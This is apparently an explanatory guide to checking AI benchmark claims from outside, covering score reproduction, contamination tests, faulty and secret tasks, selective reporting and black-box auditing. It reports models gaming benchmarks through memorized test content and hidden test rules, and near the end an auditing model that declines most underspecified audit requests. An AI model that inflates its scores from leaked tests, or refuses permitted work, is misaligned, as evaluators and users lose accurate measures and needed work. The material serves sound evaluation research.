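The re-run itself may need fixing. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a major upgrade of Epoch's harness, environments and token limits in February 2026 improved model performance significantly. Epoch also accesses OpenAI's models through an older interface, according to its documentation, and OpenAI has reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer one.

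Once the errors are dealt with, the researcher changes one factor and runs all the tasks again, not only the ones that failed. In the 500-task example, 120 tasks failed. If each had a 10% chance of success on a second try, repeating only those would add 12 successes on average, or 2.4 points, even if she had changed nothing.

Changing one factor at a time can also mislead, because factors interact. In ARC Prize's table, going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points in the standard harness and less than one point in the other. Someone who tested effort only in the second harness would conclude that it hardly matters. It is often better to switch everything to the developer's settings at once, see whether the gap closes, and then undo the changes one by one. But few outsiders could afford to trace a gap fully on OSWorld 2.0, where one run of Opus 4.8 costs roughly $7,800, or about $72 per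 task.

### How published scores compare with independent runs

Published scores on simple tests can often be reproduced. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results with published scores for one leading model from each of eight developers. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, and none was larger than one standard error. A comparison for one model could easily miss an exaggeration of three points. But across all eight models, the published scores were only 0.7 points higher on average, with a standard error of about 1 if the eight gaps are independent, so developers are unlikely to be routinely adding several points. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the result may not extend to tests that need a complicated harness.

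Accurate scores can still give a one-sided picture if the developer chooses which ones to show. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, combines many benchmarks into an index. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on it, the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Fable 5.1. This does not contradict any score on OpenAI's page, because the index covers a different mix of tasks. Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index the next day, so anyone quoting the 61 also has to name the version.

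The best-known disagreement concerns o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024. OpenAI said it solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, while Fortune (2025) reports that earlier models such as GPT-4 solved less than 2%. Epoch published its own result on 18 April 2025, after o3's release, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch's score was about 10%, close to a lower bound that OpenAI had also published in December, as a news story carried by BusinessGhana notes.

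Chance cannot explain the gap, which is about four standard errors. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing power per problem, or tested a different set of problems (OpenAI used 180 and Epoch used 290). The different problems could not explain the gap by themselves. o3's 10% score in Epoch's test amounts to 29 problems solved. Even if OpenAI's 180 included all 29, plus all ten problems that Epoch had since made public, and o3 solved those ten too, it would have scored only 39 out of 180, or 22%.

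OpenAI had also changed the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was not the version ARC Prize had tested in December. The earlier version scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort. A different model with less computing power could therefore account for much of the FrontierMath gap.

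The harness and computing power probably also mattered, since a smaller model, o3-mini, showed a similar gap. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes OpenAI's score of 32% for o3-mini at high effort, Epoch's score of 11%, and Epoch's remark that "We lack full insight into their methods." If the 25% for o3 came from the unreleased version, no outsider can now work out how much each cause contributed.

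### When the tasks are secret

Scorers keep tasks private so that developers cannot train models on them. ARC Prize has three sets of tasks. Anyone can use the public set. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set for the official scores of closed models, which means sending the tasks to the developers' servers. The developers agree to keep no data, but ARC Prize admits that some tasks may leak over time, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It uses the fully private set for its competition, and only a few trusted parties can see those tasks.

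The public therefore has to trust the scorer to run the test properly and the developer to delete the tasks. Some scorers' ties to AI companies complicate this trust. ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies, but discloses its donors and says they have no influence over what it tests or when it publishes. An academic panel reviews its methods, though not each result. xAI paid Epoch for the Grok 4 tests, and Epoch says it kept full editorial control. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post on Sol. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

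A benchmark can also be hidden from the public but available to the company whose model it tests. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and funded the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath. Epoch first disclosed the funding on the day OpenAI presented o3, and later said OpenAI had exclusive access to part of the benchmark. This access does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but an outsider cannot rule that out from the score.

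She can still check parts of the process. ARC Prize publishes its harness, its settings for each model and replays of the games, so she can run the public games and compare results. It also released the software it used to study 160 replays and reasoning traces for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Agreement on the public games would show that the harness works as described, but it would not confirm the score on the hidden games. She can check less of FrontierMath, because Epoch publishes its full prompt but only 12 of the 350 problems in the first version. With so few problems, one answer would move her score by about eight points.

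Comparing public and hidden scores can reveal overfitting, where a model does well only on tasks like those its developer has seen. ARC Prize says that the public ARC-AGI-3 games are harder, so hidden scores should be higher. When it verifies outside submissions, it accepts gaps of up to 15 points. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, which would pass even though the hidden score is lower. The 15-point tolerance is of little use for a model that scores so low, because even a hidden score of 0% would pass.

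She can also compare a scorer's rules with what it does. ARC Prize's policy limits each semi-private run to $10,000, but each of the 12 Astra runs cost over $17,000. The written policy is therefore not a complete guide to how ARC Prize tests, though this doesn't cast doubt on the scores. Under the policy, ARC Prize also runs each test only once, so outsiders can't tell how much Astra's score would vary between runs.

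If the tasks, prompts and transcripts are all secret, an outsider has only the reported number and whatever the scorer discloses about it. Forlini quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who found that Astra's system card does not give the number of items in the internal hallucination test. With 200 items, chance could easily explain a drop from 4.2% to 2%, but with 10,000 it could not.

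## Judge whether a score shows the ability it names

Suppose a researcher re-runs a coding benchmark and gets the same 80% that the developer published. The number is right, but the developer may still be wrong to present it as evidence that the model is good at software engineering. The model may have learned the answers in training, the tasks may be faulty, the developer may have published only its best result, or the tasks may have little to do with real software engineering.

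### Contamination

An outsider has several ways to look for contamination, and they need different things from the interface:

| Check | What the interface must provide | Usable on most closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the published order of the questions with shuffled orders | The probability of any text the researcher supplies | No |
| Write new or altered versions of the tasks | Ordinary answers | Yes |
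| Compare questions from before and after the training cutoff | Ordinary answers, plus a known cutoff date | Yes |
| Ask for material that appears only in the test | Ordinary answers, and ideally a way to write the start of the model's reply | Partly |

Simpler tests, which measure how predictable a single question's text is to the model, have performed poorly. Training on a question once barely changes the probabilities a model assigns to its text, while questions differ greatly in how predictable they are to begin with. A conventional question can therefore look memorized even if the model never trained on it. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which memorization tests began to work only when a text appeared 10 to 30 times in the training data. It also cites a finding that a single copy of a test barely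 raises the score, so the cases these tests miss may matter least.

Oren and colleagues avoid both problems by testing a whole benchmark at once and comparing it only with itself. If the order of the questions in the published file is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file has no reason to prefer that order. A model that read the file in training may have memorized which question follows which. The test has four steps:

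1. Split the file into about 50 blocks of neighbouring questions.
2. Record the logarithm of the probability the model gives to each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within each block at least 25 times, and average the logarithms for the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract the shuffled average from the published figure, and use a t-test to check whether the difference is above zero on average across the blocks.

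Suppose 50 differences have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 5. The standard error is 5/√50, or 0.71, so the average is 2.8 standard errors above zero. If the true average were zero, a result at least that high would occur about 3 times in 1,000.

To measure the detection rate, Oren and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each included 1 to 100 times. Their test flagged all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In a second trial, it started to work at two to four copies. When they ran it on five open models and eight benchmarks, they found little contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a school science test, which is borderline given that they ran 38 comparisons.

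The test can give false alarms when the published order is not arbitrary, for example when near-duplicate questions sit side by side. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports that the same test, run on several open models with multilingual benchmarks, flagged every model except one version of Gemma. Some of those flags may be false unless the benchmarks' creators shuffled the questions before publishing them. A developer that shuffles the questions before training would escape detection. The test also cannot be run on most closed models, because it requires the probabilities a model assigns to text the researcher supplies, and few interfaces return even the probabilities of the model's own words.

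Testing a model on altered tasks requires only its ordinary answers. The benchmark MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. Chance is unlikely to explain these drops, which would be about 1.9 and 2.5 standard errors even if repeated attempts at a task added no information. Pairing each altered task with its original makes the comparison more precise than that.

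The altered tasks may also be harder, though, which would explain why the two models fell by similar amounts. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of familiarity, the researcher needs a control model that finished training before the original tasks appeared. If the suspect model falls by 15 points and the control by 9, familiarity might explain the extra 6 points. But with this many attempts, each drop has a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of almost 6, and she couldn't distinguish it from chance.

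More direct evidence comes from material that appears only in the test. Terminal-Bench grades its tasks with tests the model cannot see. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying vocal ranges, but the hidden tests check each voice's range. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports hidden rules of this kind in the model's ordinary work on 9 of 63 tasks, and in its predecessor's on 1. An AI grader made these counts, and a model that knows music theory might guess conventional vocal ranges. In an audit that the paper partly repeats, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict its hidden rule. The model kept following the old rule, which is harder to explain by guessing.

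OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) looks for the same kind of evidence in closed models. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. In one case, Gemini received only a task's identifier and reproduced the reference fix, including its line numbers. Claude quoted a comment from the code word for word. OpenAI concludes that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training.

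These examples are convincing, but they do not show how much of any score came from memory, because OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model could recite. GPT-5 could also see the solutions and could have given hints, so OpenAI used a second AI grader to check for leaks. An outsider repeating the probe should include some code changes made after the model's training cutoff to measure the false-alarm rate, since any apparent recall of those changes must be guesswork.

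Looser probes make memorization hard to distinguish from guesswork. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, hid words or answer options in 513 benchmark questions and asked six older models to fill them in. They report signs of memorization for 72.5% of the questions. But DeepSeek-R1 partly reconstructed 76.6% of them and reproduced none word for word. A model that knows the subject can often fill such gaps without having seen the question.

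Proving that a model was trained on test questions does not show how much they raised its score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examines four open base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants. After answering one test question, some of them wrote out others from the same test, with answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a science test, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper counts every reproduced question as wrong, which cuts ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first to last among the four models.

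That correction is deliberately harsh, because ERNIE might have solved many of those questions anyway. Going by the published figures, ERNIE correctly answered about 92% of the GSM8K questions it recited and about 86% of the rest. On OpenBookQA, it correctly answered 97% of the questions it did not recite. Memory may therefore have added only a few points, unless ERNIE had also trained on the questions it did not recite.

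The remaining check compares a model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff. The model cannot have trained on the newer questions, so a lower score on them suggests that it memorized some of the older ones. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) show in *Test of Time* that the result depends heavily on how the questions are written. They had an AI model write 1,643 problems based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. Eight models did slightly better on problems from papers published after their cutoffs, by 2.2 points on average. But when the questions were abstracts from such papers with words blanked out, scores usually fell after the cutoff. In one set, three models lost between 3.5 and 5.3 points. LiveCodeBench, a coding test, is known for such a drop, but rewriting its problems removed it.

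A model may have seen the source material even if its score does not drop on newer questions. A drop could also occur without contamination, if the newer questions are harder. The rewritten problems are still useful because seeing the source papers apparently did not help the models solve them.

### Faulty tasks

A benchmark can also mark correct answers wrong or accept incomplete ones. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because an older model, o3, did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

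- In 49, the tests demanded details of implementation that a correct solution did not need. One test used a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different function name failed.
- In 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not request.
- Seven had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because o3 did not reliably solve them. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, but the audit would have missed tests so lenient that o3 always passed them.

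A model that had never seen the original fixes could score at most 83.6% if it failed all 82 of these tasks. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly mention, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. Faulty tests can therefore reward contamination, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the details that the hidden tests require.

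OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27% of all public tasks), and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34%). OpenAI estimates from these counts that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

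The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks had rejected every correct solution, no model could have scored above 70% without cheating. Some of the broken tasks instead accept incomplete work, but the engineers named this as the main problem in only 9.4% of the benchmark. Models must also have passed some tasks with other faults, whether by luck, by guessing the unstated requirements or by remembering the fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models also copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

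Outsiders could have found most of these faults, and at least one outsider did. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the requested feature. One test required a wrong answer because the benchmark had copied it from a project before the developers fixed the error. A commenter later reported checking the whole benchmark and finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Neither check needed access to a closed model, because the public tasks come with their tests and reference solutions.

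A sample of 100 tasks is enough to find a large problem but not to measure it precisely. If a researcher judges 20 of them unsolvable, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of unsolvable tasks in the whole benchmark runs from 13% to 29%. Errors in her judgement add to this uncertainty. OpenAI's two reviews, for example, disagreed about dozens of tasks.

Outsiders had no such opportunity with FrontierMath, because Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems secret. Epoch AI had reviewed a random sample a second time and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Its later analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, cautiously assumed an error rate of 10%. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed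 12. These make up 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

People who read early FrontierMath scores had to rely on error estimates that turned out to be several times too low. Keeping the problems secret helps prevent contamination, but it also means that only the few people who can see them can check them for faults.

### Selective reporting

A developer can also test a model many times and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena, which rates models by visitors' votes. It found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 over three months. The companies did not have to publish the ratings of the variants they rejected.

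Like reporting the highest score from several effort levels, publishing the best variant's rating inflates the result even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose ten variants have a true rating of 1200, and random variation in the votes gives each measured rating a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of ten independent values from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer publishes a rating of about 1215. The gain grows slowly with the number of variants:

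| Variants tested | Expected gain with noise of 10 points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues use a simulation to estimate much larger gains, but their paper is inconsistent, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation's spread of ratings was arbitrary. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which corresponds to noise of about 5 points in each rating. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the site and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

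Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance. That is correct, but a developer who runs many private tests benefits from such chance differences. When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, the ratings were 1059 and 1097, a gap of about two standard errors. Choosing between different versions can therefore raise a rating by more than chance alone would. LMArena considers this legitimate because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

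New votes gradually remove the part of the gain that comes from luck. If a rating is 15 points too high after 1,000 votes, adding 2,000 new votes reduces the expected excess to 5 points. Under rules dated April 2026, the site, now called Arena, lets any developer test several variants privately. It treats the rating of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. An outsider can save the rating on release day and compare it with the rating a month later. A fall would suggest that luck had inflated the first rating, though the outsider would have to allow for changes in the other models and in who is voting.

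When she re-runs an ordinary benchmark, she measures the model afresh, so if she gets the same score, luck probably contributed little to it. But her re-run doesn't cover benchmarks the developer left out. She can compare the list in the new system card with the previous model's and run any tests the developer dropped. The developer may have had a legitimate reason for dropping one, as OpenAI did when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified because of the benchmark's faults.

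### Whether the tasks match the ability

Even clean, sound and fully reported tasks may measure something other than the ability the benchmark is named for. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which no test can measure directly.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task that stands in for that phenomenon, and the metric that scores the answers. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. A model that reasons soundly could still fail because it misread the problem or made an arithmetic error. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid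 test of school mathematics, but think its creators should say more about how such problems relate to general logical reasoning.

Reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the papers presenting them, 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 27% relied at least partly on easily available questions, which can make a test unrepresentative. For instance, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so its questions would not predict how a model handles large numbers. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to.

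The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including several that developers now feature when they launch models. The reviewers' judgements were also only moderately consistent. When two people coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

An outsider can examine construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures the ability it names, without querying the model. She writes down the claim, lists the skills it implies, and checks which of them the tasks require and which unrelated skills could change the score. She then checks whether the benchmark's scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both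 checks to 56 benchmarks. Correlations can mislead when one model is better than another at everything. Statistical models that include several abilities are meant to address this problem.

The most direct check is to compare scores with results in real use. GPT-4, for example, passed the bar exam but often invented rulings when asked about actual cases. Only 31% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

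ArenaHard is a set of 500 prompts whose answers an AI model grades. Singh and colleagues report that its results have a 98.6% correlation with those of Chatbot Arena, which measures the preferences of real users but not the quality of finished work. By the usual standard, ArenaHard is an excellent predictor of what users prefer. But the 112% gain that Singh and colleagues found from training on Chatbot Arena data was also on ArenaHard. LMArena points out that this does not show a similar gain in human votes. If LMArena is right, a developer could raise a model's ArenaHard score without pleasing users more. A strong correlation across past models may not hold for a model trained for the test.

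To test whether a coding score predicts useful work, a researcher can give two models the same bug reports from her own organisation and ask the engineers who maintain the code whether they would accept each fix, without telling them which model wrote it. Suppose one model scores ten points higher on the benchmark, and the engineers accept 33 of its 60 fixes and 30 of the other model's. This five-point difference has a standard error of about nine points if she treats the results as independent, so it is consistent with both no advantage and a ten-point advantage. She would need about 390 bug reports to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference, or fewer if the two models tend to succeed on the same ones.

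## Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs

The researcher who measured refusals found that the model refused 30% of the medicine questions that mentioned overdoses or addictive drugs, and 1.9% of the others. She still doesn't know what triggers a refusal. To find out, she proposes an explanation, derives predictions from it, tests them on questions she didn't use to form the explanation, and reports where they fail. Her initial explanation can come from anywhere, including the model itself.

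### Test an explanation on new questions

She rereads the 90 sensitive questions and notices that 24 ask how much of a drug to take. The model refused 19 of these, but only 8 of the other 66. (These numbers, too, are invented.) She therefore proposes that the model refuses when a question both names an addictive drug and asks for an amount.

To test this, she writes 200 new questions, 50 for each combination of the two features, records her predictions, and then counts the refusals:

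| | Asks for an amount | Does not ask for an amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Names an addictive drug** | 40 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| **Names another drug** | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Her explanation predicts 50 refusals in the top-left cell and none elsewhere. It is right 40 + 44 + 48 + 50 = 182 times, or 91%. Predicting that the model never refuses would be right 152 times, or 76%. A simpler explanation, that the model refuses any question naming an addictive drug, is right only 144 times, or 72%. The two explanations disagree only about the 50 questions that name such a drug without asking for an amount, so only those questions can be used to tell which explanation predicts better.

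Equal groups of answered and refused questions make explanations easier to compare, but they do not resemble real use. The model answered almost 92% of the forum questions, so it would be hard to find an explanation that predicts its behaviour on them more accurately than "it never refuses".

Her explanation was wrong about 18 questions, and she should publish those questions with the explanation. Suppose 7 of the 10 questions about amounts that the model unexpectedly answered mention a prescription. She can add an exception for prescriptions, but she got the idea from those seven questions, so she needs to test the amended explanation on new ones.

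### Surrogate models

A surrogate model puts such an explanation into a formula. The researcher chooses some features of the inputs, queries the black box on many inputs, and picks a simple form, such as a weighted sum. She then sets the weights to make the squared differences between the formula and the black box as small as possible. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the outputs from their mean)

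A surrogate that matches every output scores 1, and one that is no better than always giving the mean output scores 0.

The refusal rates in the table are 80%, 12%, 4% and 0%. The best weighted sum of the two features is

refusal rate = −16 + 44 × (addictive drug) + 36 × (amount)

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. It gives 64%, 28%, 20% and −16%. Every prediction is off by 16 points and one is impossible, yet R² is 0.76. The trouble is that the two features act together, which a sum cannot express. If she adds their product, the formula becomes 12 × (addictive drug) + 4 × (amount) + 64 × (both), which matches all four rates exactly. But four weights can match any four rates, so the perfect score means nothing until she tries the formula on new questions.

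### What feature attributions leave out

Feature attributions are an older and more popular kind of explanation. They score each feature of an input by how much it contributed to the output. LIME (2016) makes many small changes to the input, queries the model on each changed version, fits a linear model to the results, and reports its weights. SHAP (2017) takes the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output, and divides it among the features.

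The refusal rate is 80% for a question that names an addictive drug and asks for an amount, while the average over the four kinds of question is 24%. SHAP therefore splits 56 points between these two features. Naming the drug adds 22 points if it is counted first (46 − 24) and 38 if it is counted second (80 − 42), so it gets the average, 30. Asking for an amount gets the other 26. In the table, swapping the addictive drug for another one lowers the refusal rate from 80% to 4%, a drop of 76 points rather than the 30 a reader might expect from the SHAP value.

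*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general among attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. If a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, a linear method treats each function as if it stood alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients (a common method for neural networks) have both properties.

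A model with a single input shows why these properties cause trouble. Suppose a model estimates disease risk from age alone, and its estimate at age 60 is 20%, the same as its average over all ages. Completeness then requires the attribution for age to be zero. But the estimated risk could be rising steeply, falling or flat at 60, because the attribution depends only on the estimate at that age and the average.

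For richer models, Bilodeau and colleagues show that two models can have identical attributions while differing in any two behaviours a user wants to tell apart near an input. In the worst case, then, no rule for reading the attributions has a detection rate above its false-alarm rate, so the user does no better than guessing. The theorem requires inputs that can vary continuously, a baseline that includes values away from the input, and a class of models flexible enough to represent nonlinear functions, as neural networks are. It doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear.

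A worst case over all possible models might not matter for the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images no method was reliably better than chance.

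They recommend asking a precise question and querying the model directly. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing one input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five random queries would detect a sensitive model 92% of the time with no false alarms. For ten inputs that may change together, she would need roughly 20,000 queries. Language models have no such limit on how fast the output can change, because changing one word can reverse an answer.

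*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are correlated. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use different features. A ranking for one version of a model may therefore not hold after the developer retrains it.

### A blinded test on 32 clinical models

Most explanations of closed models can't be checked against a known correct answer. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) made this check possible by planting flaws in models and asking GPT-6 Astra to audit them using only queries.

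They used the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 25 facts about each patient on entry, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient was drowsy. They trained four kinds of model on data from the patients who joined earlier: logistic regression, explainable boosting machines (which mostly add up a separate curve for each input), gradient-boosted trees and neural networks. One model of each kind predicted death within six months and another predicted death or dependency at six months, making eight clean models. They then made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 32 models.

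The models predict log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of the outcome divided by the chance of escaping it. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds turns a 50% risk into 27%, so the flaws were large:

| Flaw | How it changes the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | Subtracts 1 from the log-odds of patients who meet two or three conditions | Women who have lost half their field of vision |
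| Reversed risk factor | Turns the factor's effect into its opposite | Risk falls with age |
| Implausible step | Adds or subtracts 1 above a cut-off | Risk jumps when blood pressure passes 159 |

Astra could write code and run it in a tool that returned a model's predictions for any patients Astra made up. It audited each model three times. Its task was to write a surrogate and list the model's problems and any unexpected relationships. The prompt described the three kinds of problem but did not mention that any had been planted. Liu and Yang set the judging rules before the first run, and a program applied them. Before the runs began, they also closed a leak in the tool's error messages, which had revealed the layer that added the flaws.

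The surrogates were very accurate, with a mean R² of 0.976 on patients who joined the trial later, compared with 0.959 for a surrogate that an analyst had fitted. They were also long, with a median of 128 terms against the analyst's 42, so a doctor could test one but would find it very hard to read. Astra did worst on the neural networks, with a mean R² of 0.941. Its predictions for them were off by an average of 0.27 in log-odds, or about 7 percentage points for a patient at 50% risk.

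A high R² does not rule out a serious flaw. If log-odds had a standard deviation of 1.2, a surrogate could completely miss a one-unit shift affecting 6% of patients and still score about 0.96. The search for flaws therefore needed its own test.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always gave the same result, so Liu and Yang counted the 72 runs as 24 independent results, which gives a 95% interval from 80% to 99%. All three failures came from one model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, the smallest reversal in the study.

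A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24 flaws. The script had an advantage over Astra, because Liu and Yang knew which flaws to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors. Astra had also been told the three kinds of flaw, but it had to devise its own search and rely on its own medical knowledge. Neither result shows how well an auditor would find a kind of flaw it had not been told about.

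### Why most of the problem reports failed

Astra reported 1,132 problems, and the program could check 1,089 of them. Of these, 655 (60%) failed the check that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance, although they had expected at most 10% to fail. A report of a step or a subgroup had to describe an effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds, averaged over patients. Afterwards they sorted the failures by whether the model did anything like what Astra had reported:

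| Result | Reports | Share of those checked |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Real on average, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failures were therefore accurate reports of small things. Boosting machines and boosted trees predict in steps because of how they are built, and Astra reported about 20 problems per run on them, compared with 1.5 on the logistic regressions. Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results, so the 15% figure is less reliable than the 60%.

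The order in which Astra lists problems helps a little. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw came first. But Astra also listed problems in 21 of 24 runs on clean models, and in 11 of those runs the first problem listed did not exist. A reader who trusted the first item would reject many sound models. She can avoid this by checking each reported problem with a few more queries, which require no patient data.

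An accurate description of a model can also be misleading about the world. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, such as two conditions that together raised the risk more than expected. Only 11% of them held in later patients, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. A standard statistical scan produced a shorter list, of which 28% held. When Liu and Yang kept only the relationships that also appeared in the training data, 33% of Astra's and 30% of the scan's held, so most of the rest were probably noise that the models had learned.

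### Whether the weights would have helped

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. In the stroke study, Liu and Yang gave Astra the weights of the two clean neural networks in addition to query access. Its surrogates then had a mean R² of 0.951, compared with 0.947 with queries alone. The test covered just two networks with three runs on each, so it shows only that the weights made no large difference.

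Liu and Yang (2026) explain why in a companion study, *Computation, not weight access*. They trained neural networks on simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage and planted a relationship in some of them. When Astra had to read the weights without running any code, it recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. It was unreliable on networks with 3,457 weights, where it found one kind of relationship in only one of three runs.

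Once it could run code, Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. In 12 of the 39 runs it had only the networks' predictions, and it did as well as in the runs with the weights. To learn what a small network does, an auditor has to calculate its output for many inputs, which requires only a prediction function. Liu and Yang cite another study in which an auditor without such a tool, and with a limited number of queries, did worse than one that read the weights. An outsider who pays for every query is closer to the first auditor's situation.

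The instructions had more effect than the weights on whether Astra declined a task. Given a one-sentence instruction and no code, it declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, often because the task was not precisely defined. When Liu and Yang told it to choose a reasonable interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24 requests.

### Why a language model is harder

The stroke models have 25 named inputs, so a program can try all 300 pairs and all 2,300 groups of three. But a prompt of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms, and nobody has a list of the features that matter. The researcher has to invent features such as "asks for an amount", and testing them won't directly reveal a cause she never thought of. Named inputs also helped Astra, which could recognise that a model had the effect of age backwards because the prompt labelled the age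 input.

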